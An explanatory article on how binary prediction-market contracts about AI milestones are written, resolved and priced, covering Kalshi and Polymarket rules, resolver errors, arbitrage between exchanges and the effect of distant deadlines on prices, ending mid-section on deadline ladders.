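# Resolution criteria for binary forecasting contracts on AI capability milestones

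## How a binary contract works, from listing to payout

A binary contract pays a fixed amount, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People trade these contracts on exchanges called prediction markets, which cover future events in areas such as elections, inflation, football and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). The Information, a technology news site, reported that bets on one new AI model from OpenAI had reached nearly $10 million.

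A buyer of YES gets the $1 if the event happens, and a buyer of NO gets it if the event does not. The payout is fixed, so only the price changes. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of how prediction markets are built, contrasts this with a bet at a bookmaker, where the stake is fixed and the payout depends on the odds when the bet is placed. Two bookmaker bets on the same horse may therefore be different claims, whereas all YES contracts on the same event are identical, whatever their holders paid, so any holder can sell to anyone else.

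### The title and the rules

Take an invented contract on an invented benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure an AI system). The benchmark is the Halden Test, 500 research problems in chemistry, and the title of the contract is "Will AI pass the Halden Test by the end of 2027?" Below the title stand the resolution criteria, the written rules that fix what counts as the event, by when, and on what evidence:

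> The contract resolves to YES if the public leaderboard of the Halden Test shows any AI system with a score of 80% or more at any time between the opening of trading and 11:59 pm Eastern Time on December 31, 2027. Otherwise it resolves to NO. The exchange's staff will read the leaderboard and declare the outcome. If the leaderboard closes for good before the deadline and no system has reached 80%, the exchange will settle the contract at its last traded price.

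The payout depends on the contract's rules, though most people read only the title. Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, tells its users that the rules decide. Suppose an AI company writes on its blog in November 2027 that its new model has scored 86%, but the people who maintain the leaderboard don't add the model until February 2028. The contract pays NO because the leaderboard didn't list the score in 2027, even though in ordinary speech AI passed the test that year.

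Real contracts can have wider gaps than this. Kalshi, the other of the two largest markets, has a contract listed in the digital wallet Solflare as *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work, and there is no agreed test for it. The contract instead pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is also the source that verifies the outcome. A related contract that Solflare also lists, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, pays if a company claims to have "achieved" or "developed" AGI, but not if it describes its system as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI".

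Two platforms can also ask the same question and pay out differently. According to the law firm Steptoe, traders put about $57 million into contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. She danced and mouthed the lyrics in the halftime show but had no microphone. Polymarket paid YES. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing, and it was unclear whether she had sung, so Kalshi froze trading and paid out at the last traded price, $0.26 for each YES and $0.74 for each NO.

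### The parts of a rule set

The Halden rules have six parts, as do most real rules, though the parts may be spread across several documents. One example is the terms of Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract, which concerns the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

- The event: a named organization has the top-ranked model.
- The threshold: first place outright, since a tie does not count.
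- The deadline: any daily check of the ranking, at 10:00 am Eastern Time, after the contract's issue and before a stated date.
- The source: LMSYS, the group that published the ranking.
- The resolver, meaning whoever applies the rules and declares the outcome: Kalshi.
- The provision for the unexpected: revisions to the ranking after the contract expires do not count, and Kalshi may open a formal review before it pays.

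The organization and the date are blanks in the text, which lets Kalshi list many contracts from one set of terms. Kalshi's *AISPIKE* terms cover whether a model reaches a stated rating on the same ranking. They leave blanks for the rating, which can be anything from 0 to 10,000, and for the model, which can be one product, any model, or all models from a given country. In both documents, the directions for finding the leaderboard are expressly for convenience and not binding.

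Neither document covers what happens if the leaderboard closes. That case falls under the exchange's general rulebook, which lets Kalshi name a new source, and even a new quantity to measure, after trading has begun (Kalshi, 2025). A trader who has read the contract's own page carefully may therefore still not know all the rules that apply to the contract.

### Listing and trading

A contract begins when a platform lists it. In the United States, an exchange can list a contract without waiting for approval from the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The exchange can instead certify that the contract complies with the law, send the certificate to the CFTC and post a copy on its website, as Railbird Exchange (2026) did for a new contract in May 2026. The idea for a contract may well come from a user. Kalshi invites suggestions in its *Market FAQs* and asks for a clear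 event, a reliable data source, a time frame and a reason why traders would care.

People then trade the contract. Kalshi's *Fractional shares* (2026) describes a rule change under which prices on the exchange normally move in one-cent steps and a trader can buy as little as a hundredth of a contract. Say Anna offers 40 cents for YES on the Halden contract and Ben offers 60 cents for NO. Together they have put up exactly $1, the amount one of them will collect, so the exchange can match them without taking a side itself. A bookmaker only promises to pay, but as Rahman and colleagues point out, a prediction market holds enough money for every possible outcome from the first trade on, and a winner's dollar comes from the losers or, on some platforms, from a limited fund set aside before the market opens.

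What Anna and Ben gain or lose on each contract, before any trading fees, depends on how the contract ends:

| How the contract ends | Anna, who bought YES at $0.40 | Ben, who bought NO at $0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| YES | receives $1.00, gains $0.60 | receives nothing, loses $0.60 |
| NO | receives nothing, loses $0.40 | receives $1.00, gains $0.40 |
| Void, with a refund | receives $0.40, comes out even | receives $0.60, comes out even |
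| Void, split 50-50 | receives $0.50, gains $0.10 | receives $0.50, loses $0.10 |
| Void, at a last YES price of $0.70 | receives $0.70, gains $0.30 | receives $0.30, loses $0.30 |

More generally, a buyer of YES at price *p* gains 1 − *p* if the contract resolves YES and loses *p* if it resolves NO, while the buyer of NO on the other side has the opposite result. Anna risks 40 cents to win 60, which is a good bet if she thinks the chance of YES is above 40%. This is why traders commonly read the price as a probability.

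A contract is void when it resolves to neither side. Platforms handle this by refunding both traders, splitting the payout evenly, or splitting it at the last traded price. Only a refund leaves both traders where they began. An even split favors whoever bought the cheaper side. A split at the last price favors the side the market had recently moved towards, so a rumor in the final hour can change what each trader receives. Robinhood's *How event contracts work*, a broker's guide, mentions refunds and fallback values such as $0.50. Kalshi may use the last traded price when it cannot determine the outcome, or leave the division to a committee if that price seems unfair.

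Anna does not have to wait for the contract to resolve. If a model scores 74% in June 2027 and YES rises to 60 cents, she can sell at a profit of 20 cents a contract. The buyer takes over her position, and the dollar that she and Ben put up stays where it is.

### From the deadline to the payout

The Halden contract can resolve to YES before its deadline, but it can resolve to NO early only if the exchange intervenes. If the leaderboard shows a score of 80% in August 2027, for example, the event has happened and there is nothing left to trade. If no system reaches 80%, traders wait until the last minute of December 31. Kalshi's leaderboard terms account for this by stopping trading at the first 10:00 am after the event or at 11:59 pm on the day before the stated date, whichever comes first.

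Trading can continue after the event has occurred. Kalshi warns that a market may stay open while its staff wait for official data, and that an open market does not mean the event hasn't happened. For a contract on an AI model, the score may spread widely on social media before the source named in the rules publishes it.

Next, somebody has to declare an outcome. At Kalshi, staff do this using the named source. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* page gives a range of one hour to more than twelve after the market closes, depending mostly on when the data arrive. At Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically about $750, and anyone else then has two hours to challenge it by posting their own. Repeated challenges lead to a vote among holders of UMA, a digital token. About 1.5% of proposals are disputed, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for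 Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

Resolution is the decision on the outcome, and settlement is the payment that follows, sometimes after a delay. Under Kalshi's leaderboard terms, payment is due no later than the day after the contract expires, unless the outcome is under review. On Polymarket, an undisputed market resolves about two hours after someone proposes an outcome, and a disputed one takes four to six days. Kalshi credits cash to winners' accounts and, according to its *Market Settlement* page, charges no settlement fee on a plain yes or no. Polymarket's winners can redeem their tokens for $1 each, while the losers' tokens are worth nothing.

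### Exchanges, play-money markets and forecasting platforms

Kalshi and Polymarket both use real money and differ mainly in who resolves their contracts. Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, has its own staff and review committee, while Polymarket runs on a blockchain and relies on proposals, bonds and votes. Both need rules that a stranger with money at stake will accept, which pushes them towards events that somebody else measures or announces.

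Manifold, by contrast, uses a play-money currency called mana, which by its own account users cannot convert to cash. A winning share pays one mana. Anyone can create a market, and the creator decides how it resolves. When Manifold's founders introduced the site, they defended this choice by arguing that objective criteria make for narrow questions, and they compared the result to a drunk searching under the streetlight because the light is better there. Manifold allows a market on "Will I enjoy moving to Miami" or on whether an AI really understands chemistry. The founders' objection is central to any contract on a contested capability, since the Halden rules can be settled cleanly only because they avoid the word "understand". But on Manifold, traders must also forecast how the creator will decide. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators are expected to clarify vague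 criteria and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets, but this norm of conduct is much weaker than a rule written beforehand.

Metaculus is often listed alongside prediction markets, and Kota classifies it as one, but Metaculus does not. It has no contracts to buy, so there is no contract price. Users submit probabilities, and the site combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Each forecaster receives a score after the outcome is known.

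The scoring rule shapes forecasters' incentives, as payoffs do on an exchange. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* starts with a naive rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability given to the correct outcome. Suppose Anna believes that the chance of YES is 80%. If she states a probability *r*, she expects a score of 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), or 0.2 + 0.6*r*. That is 0.68 if she is honest and 0.80 if she claims to be certain of YES, so the rule rewards her for exaggerating. A proper scoring rule gives her the best expected score when she states what she believes. The logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome has this property.

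Forecasting platforms that don't use money face much the same drafting problem. Metaculus likens its resolution criteria to a legal contract, and only its administrators can resolve questions. They can void a question in two ways, neither of which affects anyone's score. They mark it "Ambiguous" when the facts remain too unclear, as they would be if nobody could establish what a model had scored on the Halden Test. They mark it "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed, such as if the test's makers withdrew the test before anyone took it.

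### Kinds of AI contract

Contracts and questions on AI milestones fall into a handful of kinds, according to the event that stands in for progress.

- A company's announcement: OpenAI, or any company, states that it has achieved AGI.
- A benchmark score: a model reaches a stated figure on a stated test, as in the Halden contract.
- A place on a leaderboard: a company's model ranks first on a given date or by a given date.
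- A first achievement: Kalshi's *IMOAI* contract pays if an AI wins either of two prizes tied to the International Mathematical Olympiad before a set date.
- A multi-part definition of general intelligence: a single system must pass every test on a list, for instance an exam, a long conversation and a practical task.
- An economic effect: PYMNTS Intelligence's *Settlement Source Documentation* describes "AI Disruption" contracts that settle on aggregate figures such as the share of consumers who report a given behavior in a survey.

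Forecasts of different kinds are easy to confuse when they appear side by side. The Information reported in one article that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, and that Manifold traders thought AGI was about equally likely to arise before or after 2036. The Kalshi and Polymarket odds are about what OpenAI will claim within twelve months, while the Manifold forecast is about whether anyone will have built AGI before 2036.

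## Reading a probability from the price

The argument for reading a contract's price as a probability starts from what a single trader would pay for it. This argument needs several corrections before it applies to a real contract on an AI milestone.

### What one trader will pay

Call the price of YES π and Anna's own probability of YES *q*. If she buys one contract, she gains 1 − π with probability *q* and loses π with probability 1 − *q*. On average she expects to gain

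*q*(1 − π) − (1 − *q*)π = *q* − π.

A trader who thinks YES has probability *q* expects to gain *q* − π by paying π for a YES contract that pays out $1, so she buys YES when the price is below *q*. If she thinks YES has a 50% chance and the price is 40 cents, she expects to gain 10 cents per contract. When the price is above *q*, she buys NO for 1 − π, which has the same effect as selling YES, and expects to gain π − *q*.

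This assumes Anna is risk neutral, meaning she cares only about her average gain and wouldn't mind staking her savings on a fair coin toss. It also ignores the interest she could earn elsewhere, which matters more when the deadline is far off.

If all traders were risk neutral and assigned the event the same probability *q*, the price would equal *q*, because at any other price they would all want the same side of the contract. But people trade largely because they disagree, so it is unclear whose probability the price represents.

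### Whose belief the price reflects

Advocates of prediction markets had long called the price a "market probability". Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that their arguments for this were imprecise, and worked out the price in a simple case with many risk-neutral traders, each with a fixed budget and too small to move the price alone. He also assumed that traders with bigger budgets were no more or less optimistic than the others.

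Risk-neutral traders spend their whole budget on the contract they think is underpriced. Suppose 1,000 traders have $100 each and the price of YES is 60 cents. The market balances when traders want equal numbers of YES and NO contracts, which happens when 600 of them think the chance is above 60% and 400 think it is below. The 600 spend $60,000 on YES at 60 cents, the 400 spend $40,000 on NO at 40 cents, and each group gets 100,000 contracts. When all traders have equal budgets, the price equals the share of traders whose probability is higher than the price.

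A 60-cent price therefore shows how many traders are on each side of 60%, but not how far from it they are. The average belief is lowest if the 400 pessimists think YES is impossible and the 600 optimists are barely above 60%, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It is highest if the pessimists are barely below 60% and the optimists are certain, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.84. For any price π, the mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π².

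Manski points out that this range is narrow for prices near zero or one. That is true in percentage points, but for an unlikely milestone the range is still wide in relative terms. At a price of 5 cents, the mean belief could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%, a 39-fold difference.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to an earlier draft of Manski's paper with a model of more cautious traders. Their traders have logarithmic utility, which means that each extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. Such a trader never bets everything unless certain of the outcome. With wealth *y*, the trader buys

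*x* = *y*(*q* − π) / [π(1 − π)]

contracts, where a negative number means buying NO. The important feature is that the size of the bet is proportional to *q* − π, the gap between the trader's belief and the price. When purchases of YES and NO balance, the price equals the mean belief, with each trader's belief weighted by wealth.

For example, suppose Anna has $1,000 and puts the probability at 80%, while Ben has $2,000 and puts it at 50%. The weighted mean is (1,000 × 0.8 + 2,000 × 0.5) / 3,000, or 60%. Under the formula, at 60 cents Anna would buy about 833 YES contracts and Ben would buy about 833 NO contracts, so the market balances. If Ben also had $1,000, the price would be 65 cents with the same beliefs.

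The two results differ because risk-neutral traders bet heavily on a small disagreement with the price, while traders with logarithmic utility bet very little. If YES costs 60 cents, a risk-neutral trader who puts the probability of YES at 61% bets the whole budget on it, just as one who is certain does. Suppose all traders have equal budgets, 60% of them put the probability at 61%, and the rest put it at zero. The price is 60 cents if they are risk neutral and about 37 cents if they have logarithmic utility.

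Most real traders presumably don't bet everything on a one-point disagreement, so Manski's case is extreme. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several other kinds of risk aversion. When beliefs were spread over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within about a point of the mean belief. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out and when the price was close to zero or one. Bolder traders pulled prices towards 50 cents, while more cautious ones pushed them towards the extremes.

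Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked at a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which traded at 55 cents just before the 2004 vote, when about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. They worked out which spreads of opinion would fit both numbers, and the mean belief was close to 55% under every assumption they tried. However, they note that prices tend to be more accurate near 50 cents, and that the price may not be close to the mean belief when beliefs are very spread out or cluster at two extremes. Beliefs about AGI are plausibly divided in this way, with some traders expecting it within a year or two and others dismissing the idea.

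Manski accepted the result for logarithmic utility and concluded that the price depends on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper "something of a red herring", because advocates claim that the price predicts the event well, and Manski had not offered a better way to combine what traders know. This seems right when there is a long record of similar contracts. If one in ten contracts priced at 10 cents pays out, a reader can use the price without knowing anybody's beliefs. But a contract on whether a company will announce AGI has few precedents.

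### Spread, fees and thin trading

A real contract has at least two prices, rather than the single one used so far. Octagon AI, a site that analyzes Kalshi's contracts, listed these prices for "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?" in about March 2026. The last two columns are calculated from these prices.

| Deadline | Price of YES | Price of NO | Sum | Beliefs at which neither side is a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
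| Before 2027 | $0.16 | $0.85 | $1.01 | 15% to 16% |
| Before 2028 | $0.28 | $0.73 | $1.01 | 27% to 28% |
| Before 2030 | $0.48 | $0.57 | $1.05 | 43% to 48% |

One YES and one NO together always pay $1, so prices that add up to more than $1 are the prices for buying immediately. In the last row, YES costs 48 cents and NO costs 57 cents. Buying NO at 57 cents amounts to selling YES at 43 cents, so the bid-ask spread is 5 cents. Octagon AI gave the "implied probability" as 48%, which is the price of YES. A trader who thought the probability was 45% would have had no reason to buy either side, so the prices fit any probability from 43% to 48%.

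Fees widen the range. If a trader pays a fee *f* on each contract, YES is worth buying only when *q* is above the price of YES plus *f*, and NO only when *q* is below 1 minus the price of NO minus *f*. With a fee of 1 cent, the range for the 2030 contract becomes 42% to 49%. Fees barely widen the range on some AI contracts. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, showed $71 in fees on $78,000 of trading in the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, about a tenth of a cent per dollar.

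A bigger problem with that contract is that few people trade it. As of June 2026, 504 traders had made 3,371 transactions, averaging $23 each. Those transactions total less than a hundredth of the nearly $10 million that The Information reported was bet on a single OpenAI model release.

Volume also overstates how much money is at stake, because it counts the same contract again each time someone resells it. Open interest, the number of contracts that people currently hold, is a better measure. To see how easily the price would move, a reader needs the order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell at each price. If people are offering only 500 YES contracts at 16 cents and the next offer is at 22 cents, anyone with $80 can buy all 500 and push the price of YES up by 6 cents.

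Struct put the liquidity of the Polymarket contract, roughly the money waiting in such offers, at $9,139. That is enough to keep a casual $80 trade from moving the price much, but too little to reward somebody for spending weeks investigating what OpenAI plans to announce. If few informed people have traded, the price may be wrong even when the spread is narrow. In a quiet market the last traded price can also be days old, so the current offers are a better guide.

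### When the resolver gets it wrong

A contract pays according to what the resolver declares, and resolvers make mistakes. The price therefore tracks the chance that the contract will settle as YES, which can differ from the chance that the event described in the rules will happen.

Let *q* now be the probability that the event happens. Let *a* be the chance that the resolver wrongly declares NO when it has happened, and *b* the chance that the resolver wrongly declares YES when it hasn't. The contract can settle as YES in two ways: the event happens and the resolver gets it right, or it doesn't happen and the resolver gets it wrong. The total chance is

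*r* = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*.

If a milestone has a 2% chance of happening, and the contract has a wrongful NO rate of 5% and a wrongful YES rate of 3%, then *r* = 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0484, or about 4.8%. The price should be more than double the probability of the event, even if every trader is perfectly informed. If the contract pays YES, the chance that the event happened is only 0.019 / 0.0484, or 39%.

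The same error rates do much less to an event with an even chance:

| Chance of the event | Chance of settling as YES | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 49.0% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 85.8% | 0.95 |

Resolution errors affect rare milestones most because there are many more chances to declare YES wrongly than rightly. In the first row, the 3% error rate applies to the 98% of cases in which nothing happened. The price cannot fall below about *b*, however unlikely the event becomes. Near-certain events have the reverse problem. In the last row, the chance of settling as NO is 14.2%, although the event has only a 10% chance of not happening.

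The chance of a void distorts the price further if the exchange splits the payout evenly. With a 2% chance of a 50-50 split, the 4.8% contract is worth about 5.7 cents, because a holder of YES gets 50 cents from a void even though the event almost certainly didn't occur.

These error rates are invented, but a contract on an AI announcement could plausibly resolve YES when it should not. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Earlier in the briefing, a reporter had asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman did not answer yes, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, summed up his position as "yes-ish".

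Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces that the company has created AGI. It resolves mainly on official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. Kalshi's rules, as Solflare shows them, are shorter and name only OpenAI as the source. A careful resolver would probably decide that Brockman's remark met neither set of rules. But he is an official representative, so a trader who put the chance of a mistaken YES resolution at zero would have been overconfident.

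### Can traders price ambiguity in?

Some defenders of prediction markets think ambiguous resolution criteria are a minor problem because traders can allow for them. Most contracts resolve without dispute. If about 5% are disputed, and the winner of each dispute is more or less random, a trader with small positions in hundreds of contracts will gain from some bad decisions and lose from others. Traders would demand slightly better prices for taking the risk, so spreads would widen by a few cents. On this view, ambiguity is a normal business risk, and many ordinary commercial agreements go wrong about as often.

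Critics reply that 5% would be intolerable in most financial markets, and that errors don't cancel for everyone. A trader might buy YES on one contract and NO on a related one so that each offsets a loss on the other. If the exchange voids one and refunds the stakes, the trader is left with an unprotected bet on the other. Critics also object that ambiguity makes price movements hard to interpret. A price might fall because the event has become less likely, or because traders have noticed a phrase in the rules. Defenders answer that share prices also move for many reasons, and that a reader can usually look up what caused a change.

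After the Venezuelan election of July 2024, Polymarket's prices were a misleading guide to the chance that Nicolás Maduro had won the count. The electoral authority declared him the winner, while the opposition released figures showing that Edmundo González had won. Polymarket's rules named official information from Venezuela as the primary source but also mentioned a consensus of credible reporting. Maduro's price moved between 84 and 57 cents as traders argued about which source should prevail, and Polymarket eventually paid out on González. Polymarket's AGI contract also combines official information with a consensus of credible reporting.

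Traders don't always accept such outcomes as a risk they had allowed for. After the exchanges settled their contracts on Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance differently, at least one Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC and some Polymarket users were angry (Fortune, 2026).

The defenders are largely right about traders, who need to estimate only *r*, the chance of being paid. They are wrong about readers who want to know how likely the milestone is, because those readers need *q* and have only one price from which to work out *q*, *a* and *b*. Even if traders have priced the ambiguity perfectly, a reader can't subtract it without knowing how large they thought it was.

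The argument from averaging is also weaker for AI contracts than for contracts in general. Kota's figure of 1.5% for disputed proposals covers everything on Polymarket, including many contracts with obvious outcomes. Questions about AI benchmarks often don't say whether a model may search the web or take the most common of many answers, so their rate of ambiguity is probably well above 5%. Errors in resolving AI contracts can also be correlated. If a resolver treated a vague remark as an announcement of AGI, Kalshi's contracts for 2027, 2028 and 2030 could all pay YES, so dividing money among them would not reduce the risk from that error.

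### The same event at different prices

If the price were simply the probability of an event, two exchanges would show the same price for it. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying YES on one exchange and NO on the other. For example, if YES costs 40 cents and NO costs 55 cents, the pair costs 95 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. This trade is called arbitrage, and in theory it should close the gap between the prices.

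Prices can be inconsistent even within one exchange. On Polymarket, a question with several possible answers has a separate contract for each answer, and exactly one of them should pay $1. If one YES contract for every answer costs 96 cents in total, a trader can buy the full set and make 4 cents. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders on Polymarket made about $40 million in the year to April 2025 from mismatches like this one and from mismatches between related questions.

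In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) looked for mismatches between exchanges. They collected 102,275 non-sports events from ten real-money platforms, including Kalshi and Polymarket, from 2018 to 2025. They had to match contracts by meaning because no common label identifies the same event on different platforms. They kept pairs on different platforms, in the same subject category and open at overlapping times. Software then picked the 20 most similar descriptions for each contract, and a language model compared the rules to decide whether the contracts would pay in the same circumstances. Checks against human labels put the rate of false matches below 2%.

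About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another platform. Gebele and Matthes had enough good data to compare prices on seven of the ten platforms. Even for the most heavily traded pairs, prices were typically 2% to 4% away from the level at which arbitrage stops being profitable after fees and spreads. They calculated that a trader who started in 2022 and always took the best available pair of equivalent contracts would have had about 13 times the original stake after 800 days.

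Gebele and Matthes attribute price gaps between platforms to the structure of the markets, not to disagreement about the events. To profit from a gap, a trader has to put up money on both platforms and wait until both contracts resolve, since neither platform accepts the other's contracts in exchange. Few people want to tie up enough money to close the gap. They conclude that a single "market probability" for an event does not currently exist.

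Their best-known example is less clear. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the prices of contracts on a Trump victory differed between Kalshi and Polymarket by about 3 cents on average after costs, and sometimes by 7 cents. But Polymarket's contract depended on television networks and news agencies calling the race, while Kalshi's depended on who was inaugurated in January. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge this and treat the inauguration as the narrower event. Some of the gap could therefore be justified by the chance that the declared winner would not be inaugurated.

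They also assume that each platform follows its own stated rules, which makes the profit from a matched pair look safer than it is. In the Cardi B contracts, someone who held YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would have received 26 cents from the first and nothing from the second, instead of the dollar a matched pair should pay. Someone with the opposite pair would have received $1.74. Part of the 2% to 4% may be compensation for this risk. Either way, a difference of a few cents between exchanges is weak evidence that their traders expect different things.

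### From a quoted price to a range

These corrections can turn a quoted price into a rough range of probabilities. One example is Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, with YES at 16 cents and NO at 85 cents.

1. Find the current prices of both YES and NO, and ignore the last traded price. The lower end of the range is 1 minus the price of NO, and the upper end is the price of YES. This gives 15% to 16%.
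2. Widen both ends by the fee per contract. With an assumed fee of 1 cent, the range is 14% to 17%.
3. Look for the same event on another exchange, read both sets of rules, and extend the range to include the other price if they match. If there is no match, or if few people trade the contract, allow about 3 points either way, in line with the gaps that Gebele and Matthes found. The range is now 11% to 20%.
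4. Choose plausible limits for the resolver's error rates and solve the formula for the event, which gives *q* = (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). If *a* and *b* could each be anything from zero to 5%, the lowest value is (0.11 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 6%, and the highest is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 21%.
5. Write down the event as the rules define it next to the range. Here it is an announcement by OpenAI, which is a different thing from the capability.

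The allowances in steps 3 and 4 are judgments, and someone who trusted Kalshi's staff more would choose smaller ones. For a contract at 3 cents, the same allowances would give a range from zero to about 6%. Traders could consider a milestone practically impossible even at that price, so a move from 3 to 4 cents shouldn't be reported as a one-third increase in its probability.

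## Contracts with distant deadlines and contracts on transformative AI

A trader who buys a contract with a deadline in 2031 may wait almost five years for the payout. The corrections so far don't include the cost of that wait. They also rest on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to the trader whether or not the event happens. That assumption may be false for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on the economy or society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution.

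### What the wait does to the price

Suppose YES costs 62 cents, the contract has 4.7 years to run, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. In that time 62 cents would grow to 62 × 1.04^4.7, or about 75 cents, so YES is worth buying only for traders who put its chance above about 75%. NO costs 38 cents, which would grow to about 46 cents, so NO is worth buying only for traders who put the chance of YES below about 54%. Traders whose estimates fall in between can expect to earn more from the 4% investment than from either side of the contract.

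A trader can earn an annual return *r* elsewhere, and the contract resolves in *T* years. If the trader assigns probability *q* to YES, they buy YES at price π when *q* > π(1 + *r*)^*T* and buy NO when *q* < 1 − (1 − π)(1 + *r*)^*T*. The two thresholds differ by (1 + *r*)^*T* − 1 at any price. At 4% a year, the gap is 4 percentage points for a one-year contract and about 20 points for this one.

Distant deadlines distort prices most for unlikely milestones. Suppose YES costs 10 cents, NO costs 90 cents, and 90 cents in savings would grow to $1.08 by the deadline. NO pays only $1, so buying it is a poor investment even for somebody who is certain that the event won't happen. At the same rate of growth, this is true for any YES price below about 17 cents. A few enthusiasts could therefore keep the price of a nearly impossible milestone at 15 cents, because betting against them would earn less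 than savings.

Buyers of YES may have a shorter wait than buyers of NO, because normally only YES can pay out before the deadline. For an event that would happen about halfway through the 4.7 years, if at all, YES is worth buying when its probability is above 68%, rather than 75%. Traders also have different alternative investments. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy might count on earning 10% a year from shares in AI companies, and would need to be 97% sure of YES before the contract looked better. The people most confident of fast progress may therefore have the least reason to buy YES.

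### Interest on open positions

An exchange can narrow the band by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. In December 2026 Kalshi paid 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, so a trader with a 4% alternative gave up half a percentage point a year. ForecastEx, an exchange available through the broker Interactive Brokers, paid 3.13% in July 2026.

| Interest on the position | Beliefs at which neither side is worth buying, with YES at $0.62 |
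|---|---|
| None | 54% to 75% |
| 3.13% (ForecastEx) | 60% to 64% |
| 3.50% (Kalshi) | 61% to 63% |

These bands assume that the rates last for 4.7 years, but both exchanges can change them. Kalshi pays interest only to eligible users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250 over the month. Both exchanges calculate interest on the market value of a position, so a trader earns less interest if the position loses value.

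Polymarket has paid a similar reward of 4%, but only on events it selects. In March 2026 its list had 13 events, including the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027, but none about AI. On a contract outside the list, the dollar that the two sides have put up earns nothing, and the full band applies.

Margin trading would reduce the amount of money locked up, because a trader would put up only part of the price. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) reported that an affiliate of Kalshi had obtained a margin trading license in March 2026, though Kalshi still needed the CFTC to approve changes to its rulebook. An affiliate of Polymarket applied for a similar license in July, according to The Block's *Polymarket files applications to offer regulated margin trading in US* (2026). With margin, the exchange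 would no longer hold the full $1 owed on every winning contract from the start. This matters particularly for AI contracts, because an announcement of AGI could move YES from 20 cents to nearly $1 before the exchange could collect more money from holders of NO.

### Reading a deadline ladder

A deadline ladder is a set of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines. In early April 2026, Solflare showed Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI announcing AGI at 15% for "before 2027", 26% for "before 2028" and 44% for "before 2030". An announcement in 2026 would satisfy all three contracts, so subtracting each price from the next gives the chance of an announcement between the two deadlines.

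Dividing that difference by the chance of no announcement before the period begins gives the chance a forecaster would assign once the earlier periods had passed without one. For 2027, this is (0.26 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.11 / 0.85, or about 13%. For 2028 and 2029 together, it is 0.18 / 0.74, or about 24%. If each of the two years has the same chance *h*, then (1 − *h*)² = 0.76, so *h* is again about 13%.

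| Period | Chance of an announcement in the period | Chance if there has been none before | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 15% | 15% | about 20% |
| 2027 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| 2028 and 2029 | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| No announcement before 2030 | 56% | | |

Taken literally, the prices imply that traders expected a faster pace for the rest of 2026 and a steady 13% a year afterwards. If the 13% pace continued beyond the last deadline, the total would reach 50% late in 2030.

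Subtracting prices magnifies their errors, however. If the first two prices were each off by 2 cents, the figure for 2027 could be from 8% to 17%. The cost of waiting also distorts prices more for later deadlines than for earlier ones. For a trader who earns no interest on the contract and could earn 4% elsewhere, the 15-cent price is consistent with beliefs from 12% to 15%, and the 44-cent price with beliefs from 35% to 51%. The interest Kalshi pays narrows the second range to 43% to 45%.

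In a ladder of contracts that differ only in their deadlines, the YES price for a later deadline shouldn't be lower than for an earlier one, because a milestone reached by the earlier deadline has also been reached by the later one. If it were lower, a trader could buy YES on the later contract and NO on the earlier one for less than $1 in total and be sure of receiving at least $1, provided that both contracts had the same rules and the resolver applied them in the same way. This check needs no assumptions about interest or beliefs.

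### Whether an event happens and when

A ladder's prices can be consistent and still predict dates poorly. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Whether Is Not When*, using 338 Polymarket ladders about geopolitical conflicts. One ladder covered when the United States would strike Iran. On February 21, 2026, a week before the strike, the February 28 contract cost 20 cents, the March 31 contract 63 cents and the December 31 contract 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely but did not expect it within the week.

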